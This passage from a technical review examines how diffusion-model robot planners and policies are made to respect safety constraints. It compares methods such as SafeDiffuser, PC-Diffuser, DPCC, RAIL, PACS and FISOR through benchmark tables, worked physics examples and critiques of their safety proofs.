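Giaretta and colleagues guarantee that DiRecT's output is safe if the solver finds a safe solution in the last step. This is true by construction, and would also be true of a method that denoised normally and projected once at the end. Any advantage DiRecT has over such a method is therefore in the quality of its plans. Giaretta and colleagues compared the two for up to 20 robots moving among each other, and DiRecT generated a larger share of plans that met all the constraints.

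The large-maze experiment tested ten methods on a broad and a narrow arrangement of obstacles, with 100 plans each. Plans from all the constrained methods also had to satisfy a linear model of the ball's motion, fitted to the recordings. "Roughness" is the average change in the planned velocity from one waypoint to the next.

| Method | Plans clear of obstacles (broad / narrow) | Roughness (broad / narrow) | Seconds per plan (broad / narrow) |
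|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% / 0% | 0.057 / 0.057 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance on the noisy plan | 4% / 0% | 0.055 / 0.056 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Gradient guidance on the estimated clean plan | 4% / 0% | 0.056 / 0.056 | 3.6 / 3.6 |
| Projection | 100% / 42% | 0.002 / 0.018 | 46 / 113 |
| Primal-dual | 100% / 91% | 21.3 / 21.3 | 6.0 / 5.2 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0% / 0% | 2.2 / 5.5 | 5.7 / 6.0 |
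| SafeDiffuser, robust | 100% / 0% | 0.008 / 0.419 | 149 / 510 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 100% / 76% | 0.003 / 0.031 | 487 / 1,424 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 100% / 0% | 0.005 / 0.059 | 129 / 385 |
| DiRecT | 100% / 100% | 0.002 / 0.002 | 18 / 98 |

Nearly all the plans in the primal-dual row avoid the obstacles, but they are over 300 times as rough as Diffuser's, so a real ball could hardly follow them. If methods were ranked only by how often they violate constraints, this one would be close to the top.

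DiRecT performed much better than the rival methods, but Giaretta and colleagues adapted those methods themselves. The added motion model makes the problem much harder than the one they were designed for, and the general-purpose solver often failed to find a solution within its 200 iterations in the narrow maze. The augmented Lagrangian method removed almost all violations in Zhang and colleagues' tests but none of the unsafe plans in this comparison. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, the ranking may not hold for other tasks. DiRecT also takes 18 to 98 seconds per plan, which is too slow for frequent replanning, although it needed only 0.7 seconds for 16-step plans on a robot arm.

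The methods differ less when the constraint is simple. Giaretta and colleagues imposed a speed limit on a diffusion policy for the block-pushing task, generating two distinct motions at a time. Without enforcement, 65% of samples stayed within the limit. With either projection or DiRecT, all of them did. Task completion was 0.93 without constraints, 0.91 to 0.92 with DiRecT and 0.89 to 0.90 with projection, and each sample took between 0.37 and 0.49 seconds. A speed limit is convex and the nearest permitted motion is easy to compute, so hard constraints are probably closest to practical use in this setting.

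### What every method needs

All these methods need a constraint that can be written as a formula in the plan's coordinates. SafeDiffuser and the two penalty-based methods also need its gradient. Projection and DiRecT need a solver that can find the nearest safe plan, which is hard when obstacles leave several separate gaps. If no safe plan exists, a solver can report failure, but the penalty-based methods will still output a plan.

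The software also needs the obstacles' locations when it plans. Zhang and colleagues suggest building constraints from camera images, or training a network on past violations when no formula for the constraint is available. Either way, the guarantee applies only to the estimated obstacle. They predict a moving obstacle's position from its current velocity, so the constraint will be in the wrong place if the obstacle turns.

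Most of the guarantees cover only the waypoints, not the motion between them, and none ensures that the robot will follow the plan, a problem the next section examines. Some hazards, such as startling a person who is holding a knife, are hard to express as a formula, and even ordinary walls can be left out of the constraints. In Giaretta and colleagues' mazes, the constraints described the added obstacles and the ball's motion, while the model was expected to learn the walls from its training data. Several of the competing methods often produced plans that went through the walls.

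## Does a safe plan lead to safe execution?

A plan is a list of waypoints, the places where the machine should go next. Ku and Lyu object that SafeDiffuser and similar methods certify the waypoints but not the motion a vehicle makes when a controller tries to drive it through them. The vehicle has mass, limited braking and a limited steering angle, and a constraint on waypoints includes none of these.

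Tests that check both the plan and the executed motion show a large difference in safety between the two. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a limit on its torso height. SafeDiffuser's plans kept to the limit, but it had a violation rate of 85% in execution. Two similar planners based on flow matching also produced safe plans but had violation rates of 60% and 99% in execution. In a simulated warehouse, the rate was 19% with SafeDiffuser and 25% with plain Diffuser, so certifying the plan made little difference there.

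### How plan and motion come apart

Even if a plan is safe, the machine may be unable to follow its waypoints. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a lorry blocks the road 10 metres ahead. A planner that moves every waypoint out of the lorry produces a plan that satisfies the constraint by stopping the car in time. But if the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², it needs $15^2/(2\cdot 8)\approx 14$ metres to stop, so it hits the lorry.

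Even a machine that reaches every waypoint may collide between two of them. If two waypoints lie on the edge of a round obstacle of radius $r$, a distance $d$ apart, the straight line between them cuts into the obstacle by

$$r-\sqrt{r^2-d^2/4}.$$

For $r=1$ metre and $d=0.4$ metres, that is 2 centimetres, which a small safety margin covers. In the local traps of the previous section, $d$ can reach 2 metres. The line then runs through the centre, and no reasonable margin helps.

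The world can also change while the robot executes a chunk, as in the earlier example of the hand and the kettle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends giving each chunk an expiry time, after which the robot must check it again or switch to a feasible fallback. The survey also warns that guarantees proved for continuous time don't automatically hold for a controller that samples the world at intervals or acts after a delay.

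### PC-Diffuser: certifying a simulated drive

Ku and Lyu's own method, PC-Diffuser, simulates the car driving along the plan and applies the safety condition to that simulated drive. It builds on an existing driving model, Diffusion Planner, which generates future paths for the car and its neighbours together. Each denoising step works as follows:

1. Estimate the clean plan behind the current noisy one.
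2. Put every neighbour whose predicted path comes too close on a watch list, and keep it there for the remaining denoising steps.
3. Simulate a standard tracking controller that follows the waypoints. It outputs steering and acceleration, and a *kinematic bicycle model*, which represents the car by one front and one rear wheel, computes the resulting motion.
4. Keep the steering, but change the speed by the smallest amount that satisfies a barrier condition for every vehicle on the watch list.
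5. Add noise to the corrected drive and pass it to the next denoising step.

After the last step the car executes the first action and plans again.

The barrier function $h$ is the gap between two vehicles. Ku and Lyu represent each vehicle by a line along its length, and take the shortest distance between the two lines minus a safety distance. With the steering fixed, each metre the car travels changes the gap by some amount $c$, which depends on the vehicles' positions and the steering angle. At speed $v$, the condition is

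$$c\,v \ge -\alpha(h).$$

If $c$ is positive, the car is moving away and any speed is allowed. If $c$ is negative, the speed may be at most $\alpha(h)/|c|$. For a car heading straight at a parked van, $c=-1$. If $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, for example, the car may travel at up to 10 m/s when the gap is 20 metres and up to 5 m/s when the gap is 10 metres.

Ku and Lyu keep the steering fixed because a swerve takes the car off the path the model learned, perhaps into the next lane. In one example, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. With an optimiser that was free to change the steering, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, and SafeDiffuser produced a plan no car could drive. With PC-Diffuser, the car waited for the traffic to pass and then turned.

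### The nuPlan results

Ku and Lyu tested the method on nuPlan, a benchmark based on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. The other cars in the simulation follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. The score, from 0 to 1, combines progress, comfort and rule-keeping, and can fall to zero after an at-fault collision.

| Method | Collision rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
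| Diffusion Planner alone | 100% | 0.00 |
| Gradient guidance | 74.29% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 81.43% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 78.57% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 88.57% | 0.07 |
| Predictive control with barrier constraints | 79.29% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10.29% | 0.59 |

The first row shows 100% because Ku and Lyu tested only on scenarios in which Diffusion Planner collides. There are 68 of these, about 7% of Val14, a standard validation split. PC-Diffuser still collided in 7 of them.

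Selecting scenarios this way favours any change to the planner. Generation is random, so some of the 68 collisions may have been bad luck that a second run would not repeat. The other methods give a rough idea of how many, since they lowered the rate only to between 74% and 89%. Luck therefore probably explains at most a quarter of the collisions, and PC-Diffuser's improvement is much larger than that. (The other methods' percentages correspond to fractions of 70 scenarios, not 68, so they may have run on a slightly different set.)

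A test set containing only scenarios where the base planner collided can't be used to detect new collisions that the filter causes in other scenarios. For ordinary driving, Ku and Lyu report composite scores, which rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on all of Val14 and from 0.69 to 0.78 on Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenarios. If scores on 7% of Val14 rose from 0 to 0.59, those scenarios account for 0.04 of the 0.05 gain. The filter seems to have left scores on the other 93% mostly unchanged.

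Removing the vehicle model and tracking controller raised the collision rate on the challenge set to 21%, the largest effect of any component. Correcting the plan only once, after denoising, gave a rate of 17%. A single correction takes one and a half times as long as the base planner. Repeated correction takes five times as long and allows two plans per second, so a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres between plans.

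### What the proof leaves out

Ku and Lyu prove that the car always has a permitted speed. If driving on would shrink the gap too fast, the car can choose $v=0$. The left side of the condition is then zero, and the condition holds because $\alpha(h)$ is never negative. They conclude that a car that starts with a positive gap will keep a positive gap.

The proof assumes the car can choose its speed freely, but a real car can choose only how hard to brake. If the car approaches the parked van at the highest speed that $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$ allows, then $v=\kappa h$. The gap shrinks at rate $v$, so the car has to brake at $\kappa v$. For $\kappa=0.5$ per second, ordinary brakes can manage the 5 m/s² required at 10 m/s, but not the 15 m/s² required at 30 m/s. Choosing $\alpha(h)=\sqrt{2ah}$ would fix this case, since it requires the same deceleration $a$ at every speed.

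It would not help when the hazard appears suddenly. If the van pulls out and leaves a gap of 10 metres in front of a car doing 15 m/s, the linear condition requires the car to slow to 5 m/s immediately. Ku and Lyu compute acceleration as the change in speed divided by the time step, which for a step of 0.1 seconds gives $-100$ m/s², about ten times gravity. An earlier formulation in the same paper restricts acceleration to admissible values, but the speed-based version, which the proof and the algorithm use, has no such limit. The solver also has slack variables, which let it violate the condition for a penalty, and it sometimes used them in the tests. By the theorem, slack should be unnecessary while the gap is positive, so the tests must have included situations that the theorem doesn't cover.

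The guarantee also holds only for stationary obstacles, because the proof differentiates the gap only along the vehicle's own motion. Suppose an oncoming car is 10 metres away and approaching at 15 m/s. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the gap may shrink by at most 5 m/s, but it shrinks by 15 m/s even if the vehicle stops, so no speed satisfies the condition once the other car's motion is included.

PC-Diffuser accounts for moving cars in other parts of the method. It measures the gap at every simulated moment using the neighbours' predicted positions, and each denoising step updates those predictions. This probably explains much of its success on nuPlan, but it protects the car only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. Ku and Lyu acknowledge that the method has limited ability to anticipate how human drivers react, and suggest probabilistic barrier functions as a remedy.

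Another, smaller gap is that the theorem requires a single closest pair of points on the two vehicles' lines, which Ku and Lyu call the generic case. It therefore doesn't cover two cars side by side in parallel lanes, which have more than one closest pair.

### DPCC: leaving room for a wrong model

Any vehicle model is somewhat wrong, so a drive that is safe in simulation, but with no margin, can be unsafe in reality. *Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints* (Römer, von Rohr and Schoellig, 2024) addresses this error directly. Its method, DPCC, generates states and actions together. At every denoising step, it projects the plan to satisfy both the constraints and a motion model, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$.

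DPCC then shrinks the permitted region, a technique called *constraint tightening*. Suppose the real next state never differs from the model's prediction by more than $\gamma$. The planner accepts a predicted state only if every state within $\gamma$ of it satisfies the original constraint. The real next state is one of these, so it satisfies the constraint too. The same argument applies at each time step, so the constraint holds for the whole run.

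The argument is simple and applies to execution, but it assumes that a permitted plan exists at every step. The robot could still approach a wall so fast that no available action would stop it in time. The bound $\gamma$ must also be correct, and Römer and colleagues estimated theirs from 100 unconstrained runs.

"Diffusion Predictive Control with Constraints" tests its method, DPCC, on a simulated robot arm that moves its tip past six obstacles to a goal line. The test adds new forbidden areas that most of the demonstrations pass through. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

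| Method | No tightening | With tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.07 | – |
| Gradient guidance | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Repeated projection, no motion model | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| One projection after denoising, with motion model | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| DPCC | 0.49 | 0.98 |

Projection without a motion model moved each plan out of the forbidden areas, but it did not help because the arm could not follow the corrected plans. With a motion model, most of the improvement came from tightening the constraints. About one DPCC run in 50 still broke a constraint. The theorem rules this out when its assumptions hold, so at least one of them must have failed in those runs.

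Using a crude model worked much better than using none. When Römer and colleagues gave DPCC a time step that was wrong by a factor of four, the share of safe and successful runs fell to 0.86 or 0.77, depending on the direction of the error.

### D-SafeMPC: giving the optimiser a better start

DPCC's projection is a form of *model predictive control*, in which a controller repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future motion and executes only its beginning. Obstacles divide the search space into many separate regions, and a solver that starts from a bad plan may not find a safe one in the time available.

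*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) therefore guides the plan at each denoising step. One gradient, based on a barrier function, pushes the plan away from obstacles, and another pulls it towards the goal. In the second half of the denoising steps, model predictive control then projects the guided plan onto the set of safe and drivable plans. Guidance alone does not guarantee a safe or drivable plan, but it gives the solver a better starting point.

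With static obstacles, D-SafeMPC's rate of reaching the goal safely was 0.80, below the best DPCC variant's 0.90. With moving obstacles, its rates in three settings were 1.00, 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.80, 0.60 and 0.75 for the best DPCC variants. Each planner had only 20 evaluations per setting, so the static difference is weak evidence, but the three moving-obstacle results together are more convincing. Tightening was less reliable here than in DPCC's own tests. It lowered one variant's static score from 0.90 to 0.70, perhaps because it closed off narrow passages.

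Sayar and colleagues assume that the planner knows where every obstacle will be throughout the planning horizon. This is reasonable for testing the optimiser, but it leaves out the hardest part of moving among people, which is predicting where they will go. They also ran the method on a physical arm, with its dynamic limits scaled to 5% to keep controller errors small. At that speed the arm can follow almost any plan, so the demonstration hardly tests how far the executed motion might depart from the plan.

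### Reachability: covering everything that could happen

Instead of predicting what a person will do, a safety check can allow for everything the person could do. The *reachable set* of a system at time $t$ contains every state it could be in by then:

$$\mathcal R(t)=\{\chi(t;x_0,u)\;:\;x_0\in\mathcal X_0,\ u(\cdot)\in\mathcal U\}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the state that results from starting at $x_0$ and applying the inputs $u$. The set $\mathcal X_0$ contains all starting states consistent with the measurements, and $\mathcal U$ contains all inputs the system can produce. If a camera locates a hand to within 2 centimetres and the hand moves at up to 2 metres per second, after 0.1 seconds it must be within 22 centimetres of the measured position. If the robot's reachable space doesn't overlap with that region, the robot and the hand can't collide, whatever the person intends.

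Exact reachable sets require a lot of computation. *Physical AI* notes that grid-based methods scale exponentially with the number of state variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, and a grid with 50 points for each would have about $6\times10^{23}$ cells. Practical methods compute a larger set that has a simple shape and is guaranteed to contain the true one. These methods never miss a possible collision as long as the assumed bounds hold, but they sometimes flag one that cannot happen.

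A reachability check is most useful together with a fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that combine a nominal policy, which performs the task, with a backup policy, which only keeps the system safe. For a diffusion policy, one simple rule is that the robot starts a new chunk only if the filter has verified both the chunk and a safe stop from its end. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop the filter verified. The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop, even when the diffusion model's output is wrong.

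*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) states that when the backup is to brake, the filter's horizon must exceed the stopping time under maximum braking. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs one second to stop. A filter that checks only the next half second could approve a motion after which a collision is unavoidable.

### RAIL: verify the chunk or use the stored stop

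*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) is such a filter for diffusion policies and for ACT, a competing chunk-based policy. To check the motion between actions, RAIL bounds each joint's angle over short intervals and computes a region that contains everything the arm could sweep through. It also searches for a stopping manoeuvre from the end of the chunk. The filter does this while the robot executes the previous chunk. The bounds depend on a maximum acceleration, which Jung and colleagues took from the demonstrations and raised slightly, so the bounds could be invalid if a policy moved more abruptly than its demonstrators.

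In the larger of two simulated mazes, a diffusion policy reached the goal every time, but only 15% of its runs were free of safety violations. Jung and colleagues had trained it on data that broke the new safety rules, which made violations likely. With RAIL, 95% of runs were both successful and safe. With the backup planner alone, only 49% were, because it plans only a short way ahead and gets stuck.

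Picking up a can among clutter was harder. The share of safe and successful runs rose from 58% to 68%, but the average run took almost twice as many steps because the filter kept rejecting the policy's motions. The ACT policy's share fell from 62% to 58%. Across eight versions of the diffusion policy that executed 16 actions per chunk, the change ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 10. With 8 actions per chunk, all eight versions improved. Some policies had evidently succeeded by pushing obstacles aside.

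RAIL had no collisions in any simulated test and also ran on a physical arm. It took 0.42 seconds per plan there and assumed that all obstacles stood still. That assumption is a serious restriction near people, who can move a long way in that time.

### PACS: braking along the intended path

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed a filter called PACS for robot arms working near moving people. PACS first converts the whole action chunk into a smooth trajectory within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Then, a thousand times per second, it checks a short continuation of that trajectory followed by a stop along the same path. The arm brakes if the robot's and the person's reachable spaces could overlap before the stop is complete. This addresses all three problems, because the arm can follow the trajectory, the check covers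 continuous motion, and the filter responds to new measurements within milliseconds instead of waiting for the next chunk.

Braking changes the timing of the arm's motion but not its path. Römer and colleagues also leave explicit velocity readings out of the policy's inputs, so that a slow or stopped arm doesn't produce inputs unlike those in the training data.

For tasks that require touching a person, PACS can allow contact below an energy limit. The limit was 0.265 joules for an unclamped hand, 0.014 joules for a clamped one, and 0.001 joules for a fork moving towards a face.

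The PACS safety filter was tested on a physical arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand, and moved a fork to a mouth. Without the filter, the arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run contained a violation. With the filter, there were no violations, and task success was 0.80, compared with 0.79 without it. The measured feeding trials used a printed face, and a person took part only in a demonstration.

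Römer and colleagues also tried a conventional barrier-function filter, which pushes the arm sideways out of danger. The filter succeeded in 43% of runs on the sorting task, compared with 80% for PACS. In the recorded paths, the arm left the region the demonstrations covered, and the policy often failed to recover afterward.

The simulated comparison looks even more one-sided, with average success of 0.04 for the barrier filter and 0.69 for PACS, but the weak baseline may exaggerate PACS's advantage. The barrier filter scored zero on the simulated can task, while *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) reports 0.61 for a barrier filter on a version of the same task with a different moving obstacle.

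### When stopping is not safe

All this assumes the robot is safe once it has stopped. That is a fair assumption for an arm bolted to a table, but Ku and Lyu point out that emergency braking can itself be dangerous in dense traffic. This objection partly applies to PC-Diffuser, since it too can only change speed, but it can slow down earlier and more gently, as part of the plan.

A stopped robot can also be hit. Moroncelli and Roveda simulated a robot with a verified braking backup crossing a pedestrian's path. No contacts occurred during a certified step, but 50 occurred after the robot had stopped. Engineers use the term *passive safety* when a robot doesn't run into anyone, even though someone may still run into it.

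Some machines can't safely stop or weaken their actions. In the same study, a filter kept a simulated quadrotor out of every no-fly zone but crashed it in 56% of episodes, because editing the thrust also changes how the vehicle tilts. Another filter kept a humanoid within an effort limit by scaling down its joint torques, but the humanoid fell in 74% of episodes. A drone needs a fallback such as a verified hover, and a walking robot needs one that keeps its balance.

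### Inside or outside the model?

The designs differ in where they apply corrections. A filter outside the diffusion model is easier to certify because the proof does not depend on the network. But the filter acts after the network has finished, so its corrections can push the robot into states outside the network's training data. Ku and Lyu argue for correcting inside the denoising loop, where the network can adapt the rest of the plan. Safety is then harder to prove, because the guarantee must hold for the final output and later denoising steps can undo a correction. Römer and colleagues, writing about PACS, reply that corrections inside the loop still change the policy and are mostly too slow except for simple systems or offline planning.

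Where the correction is applied seems to matter less than either side implies. On Ku and Lyu's challenge set, a single correction after denoising removed most of the collisions, leaving a rate of 17%. Repeating the correction inside the denoising loop lowered the rate to 10%, a difference of four or five scenarios. In the DPCC tests, a single projection at the end was nearly as safe as repeated projection (0.96 against 0.98), but the arm took 79 steps to reach the goal instead of 69.

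Moroncelli and Roveda compared the two approaches directly on the can task, using the same trained policy, motion predictor and safety margins. They imposed five new constraints, including moving obstacles, a ceiling and an effort limit. These are the averages over the five:

| Method | Task done and constraint kept |
|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 0.17 |
| Filter on the finished actions | 0.49 |
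| Projection inside denoising | 0.49 |
| DPCC | 0.52 |
| Certify eight samples, then choose | 0.82 |

The last row is CAST, the paper's own method, which avoids editing actions where possible. It samples eight action chunks, discards those that fail the safety check, and executes the one that a learned critic rates highest. If none passes, it falls back on a filter or a verified stop. Most of the gain comes from the critic, which also helps avoid the policy's ordinary mistakes, so not all of the gain is due to better handling of safety. The order of checking and choosing matters when a correction would be large. Under the effort limit, choosing first and filtering afterwards scored 0.46, against 0.70 for CAST.

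Choosing a safe chunk is not always enough, because the chunk may lead to a place where the policy has no safe continuation. Moroncelli and Roveda blocked one of two routes that a simulated wheeled robot had learned. CAST sometimes committed to the blocked route and stayed stopped in front of the obstacle. It succeeded in 81% of runs. A variant that also simulated the policy's next eight decisions succeeded in 99%, but took 10 to 50 times as long per decision.

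Some systems combine a safe plan with a check on execution. *MA-SafeDiffuser* constrains the denoising steps, then filters the first movement again and limits its length. It describes this second filter as essential for the applied control. Jang and colleagues generate one future state at a time instead of denoising a whole plan, so generation and execution advance through time together. A barrier condition filters only the control input about to be applied. Their planner had no violations on the hopping robot, but its violation rate was 20% on one simulated racing track, and they don't prove that the filter will always find a permitted input.

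An outside filter works equally well for a conventional RL policy, since it doesn't use the network's internals. But a diffusion policy gives the filter a sequence of actions to work with. When Römer and colleagues made PACS treat each action separately, average success in simulation fell from 0.69 to 0.41, because the filter had a shorter path along which to plan the motion. A diffusion policy can also generate other samples if one fails the check, which a deterministic RL policy cannot do.

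## Can a model learn to respect safety limits from its training data?

The filters and samplers described so far need a rule to check, such as a minimum distance or a speed limit. Sometimes nobody can write that rule down. An operator watching recordings of a robot arm serving drinks may be able to mark when it moved too roughly, even without a formula for "too roughly". The model then has to learn the limit from those marks.

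### Average cost and hard limits

Researchers usually turn such marks into a cost $c$, which is zero when nothing is wrong and positive otherwise. Constrained offline RL then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le l, \qquad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon .$$

Here $l$ is the cost limit, and the second condition keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour $\pi_\beta$.

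The limit applies to the average over episodes. An average cost of 1 can come from 99 harmless episodes and one that costs 100. If each episode has a 1% chance of costing 100, a test of 60 episodes has a 55% chance of including no such episode. A hard constraint instead requires every state of every episode to be safe, or $h(s_t)\le 0$ for all $t$.

Like the primal-dual sampler, conventional methods often handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, but they adjust it during training. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes training unstable, because the policy, the estimates of return and cost, and the multiplier all depend on one another. They also found that methods that constrain only the average cost sometimes ended up with a higher cost when the limit was tighter.

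### Combining labels in Decision Diffuser

Decision Diffuser treats a constraint as a label, like the return labels described earlier. Ajay and colleagues trained it on demonstrations that each carried one constraint label, then combined several labels at run time:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k) + \omega\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y_i,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)\big).$$

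Each bracket is proportional to the gradient of $\log p(y_i\mid x_k)$, so adding the brackets corresponds to multiplying the probabilities of the separate labels. This product equals the labels' joint probability only if they are independent given $x_k$.

Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each constraint gives the correct joint probability for a finished plan, because the plan determines whether each constraint is met. For a noisy plan, the result is usually wrong. Suppose a robot has to stop inside a large circle but outside a smaller one with the same centre. For some noisy plan, the clean endpoint has a probability of 0.3 of lying inside the small circle, 0.4 of lying between the circles and 0.3 of lying outside the large one. Each constraint then holds with probability 0.7. Multiplying gives $0.7^2=0.49$, but the true probability of meeting both is 0.4. In the extreme case, where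 two labels have the same meaning, multiplying doubles the guidance strength.

Ajay and colleagues ran this two-circle task with 1,000 trajectories, none of them labelled with both constraints. The planner met either constraint alone every time and both together 91.3% of the time.

Their larger test used 10,000 demonstrations of a simulated arm stacking blocks, each labelled with one rule of the form "block $i$ above block $j$". With a single rule, the success rate was 58.0% for stacking and 62.7% for rearranging, compared with 45.6% and 58.9% for Diffuser. With combined rules it was 60.3% and 67.2%, so combining them did not visibly reduce success. But between 33% and 42% of attempts still failed, which would be unacceptable for a safety limit. Two conventional offline RL methods, BCQ and CQL, never succeeded, though neither is designed for constraints.

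Ajay and colleagues report that the independence assumption can be violated somewhat, as long as some trajectory meets all the constraints. If none does, the planner produces incoherent motion and gives no warning.

### FISOR: learning which states can still be kept safe

A state can be free of cost and already hopeless. The car that is doing 15 metres per second with a lorry 10 metres ahead has hit nothing yet, but no braking will save it. Zheng and colleagues built their method, FISOR, around this distinction. It learns the function

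$$V_h(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),$$

the worst violation that follows from $s$ under the best possible policy. A state is *feasible* if $V_h(s)\le 0$. This is the reachability idea from the previous section, estimated from recordings instead of a model of the motion.

FISOR proceeds in four stages:

1. Train $Q_h(s,a)$ towards $(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\}$, where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum carries a later violation back to the states that lead to it.
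2. Fit $V_h(s)$ close to the lowest $Q_h$ among the recorded actions. The algorithm therefore never has to guess the value of actions nobody tried.
3. Give each recorded action a weight. In feasible states the weight is zero if $Q_h(s,a)>0$ and grows exponentially with the action's advantage in reward otherwise. In infeasible states it ignores reward and favours actions that reduce the violation.
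4. Train a diffusion policy on the recordings, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

At run time FISOR samples 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$. It needs no guidance gradient, so it avoids the drift that strong guidance can cause.

Zheng and colleagues also tried defining the feasible region by expected cost, counting a state as safe only if its expected cost was zero. Small estimation errors then made many safe states look unsafe. The average return across eight tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset.

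The feasible region depends on the recordings as well as the physics. If the robot can stay safe only through an emergency manoeuvre that isn't in any recording, FISOR will treat the state as infeasible. Since $V_h$ and $Q_h$ are learned estimates, the hard constraint in the objective doesn't guarantee zero violations in practice.

### DRCORL: using diffusion only for training

Denoising makes a policy slow. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Trade Off Safety*, therefore use a diffusion model $\mu$ of the recorded behaviour only to train a simpler policy. Their method, DRCORL, trains a Gaussian policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

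$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]-\tfrac1\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu\big),$$

where $Q_r$ estimates return and a smaller $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the data. The gradient of the second term needs only the diffusion model's score, so training doesn't have to run the whole denoising process. The robot runs only the Gaussian policy, which is a conventional policy by the definition used here.

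This form of the divergence heavily penalises actions that are improbable under the data. If demonstrators pass a pillar on both sides, this penalty pushes the Gaussian towards one side, whereas an ordinary fit would centre it on the pillar.

Guo and colleagues compare the estimated cost with a band around the limit $l$. Training improves only reward when the estimate is below the band and reduces only cost when it is above. Within the band, training averages the two gradients after removing from each any part that opposes the other. Because underestimating cost would be dangerous, they train several cost estimators and use the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

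They also prove a bound on the policy's expected discounted cost:

$$V_c^{\pi}\le V_c^{\pi_\beta}+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step, $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ limits the divergence from the recorded behaviour, and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ accounts for differences in the cost of actions. Guo and colleagues read this as a guarantee that the policy is at least as safe as the recordings, but the extra term can exceed the largest possible cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}=0.01$, the $c_{\max}$ part alone adds about 1,400, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100. Even a policy that imitated the recorded behaviour perfectly would only be as safe as that behaviour.

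With a cost limit of 10, DRCORL stayed within the limit on all four simulated running tasks in its main comparison, with returns between 0.68 and 0.88. CPQ, the best conventional method by this measure, stayed within the limit on three tasks, but its return on one of those was −1.01. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations remain hard to achieve.

### Cost limits that change at run time

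FISOR has no adjustable limit. A delivery robot might need a strict limit near a school and a looser one in an empty warehouse, without retraining. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a diffusion planner for this, called SDGD. For a plan $\tau$ with total cost $C(\tau)$ and return $R(\tau)$, they aim to sample from

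$$p^*(\tau\mid l)\ \propto\ p(\tau)\;\mathbb 1[C(\tau)\le l]\;e^{\lambda R(\tau)} .$$

The middle factor is zero for any plan whose cost exceeds the limit, so the ideal distribution gives that plan zero probability, however high its reward. SDGD approximates this factor by using $l$ as a label in classifier-free guidance, and uses a gradient to steer plans toward higher reward.

Chen and colleagues avoid cost gradients because, on several tasks, the costs that networks predicted from noisy plans had a low and unstable correlation with the true costs. When they reversed their method to use a gradient for cost and a label for reward, the planner exceeded the limit on all five tasks tested, with costs between 1.1 and 9.4 times the limit.

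The reward gradient can still raise cost, since risky plans often have higher rewards. SDGD therefore relabels the rewards used to train the reward network. If a recorded trajectory incurs any cost in its first few steps, SDGD subtracts a penalty large enough to rank it below every trajectory that incurs none in those steps. Only the first steps count because the robot executes them before it replans, while later ones can still change. Without this relabelling, strong reward guidance exceeded the safety limit. The analysis shows, to a first approximation, that relabelled guidance adds less cost than ordinary reward guidance, but it doesn't bound the cost itself.

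A single trained model kept within safety limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks, and also when the limit changed from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode. Stronger label guidance lowers both cost and return. In simulated driving, with the reward gradient at its strongest, raising the label guidance from 2 to 9 in Decision Diffuser's notation cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.21 times the limit and the return from 0.51 to 0.31. Guidance that strong might also produce plans the vehicle can't follow, but the test measured only cost and return. SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second, which is slow for a moving vehicle.

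Another planner, MPDiffuser, generates 16 plans and scores them with learned cost and reward functions. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) reports high returns within cost limits of 20, 40 and 80. These limits are looser than those in the comparison below, so the results aren't comparable.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

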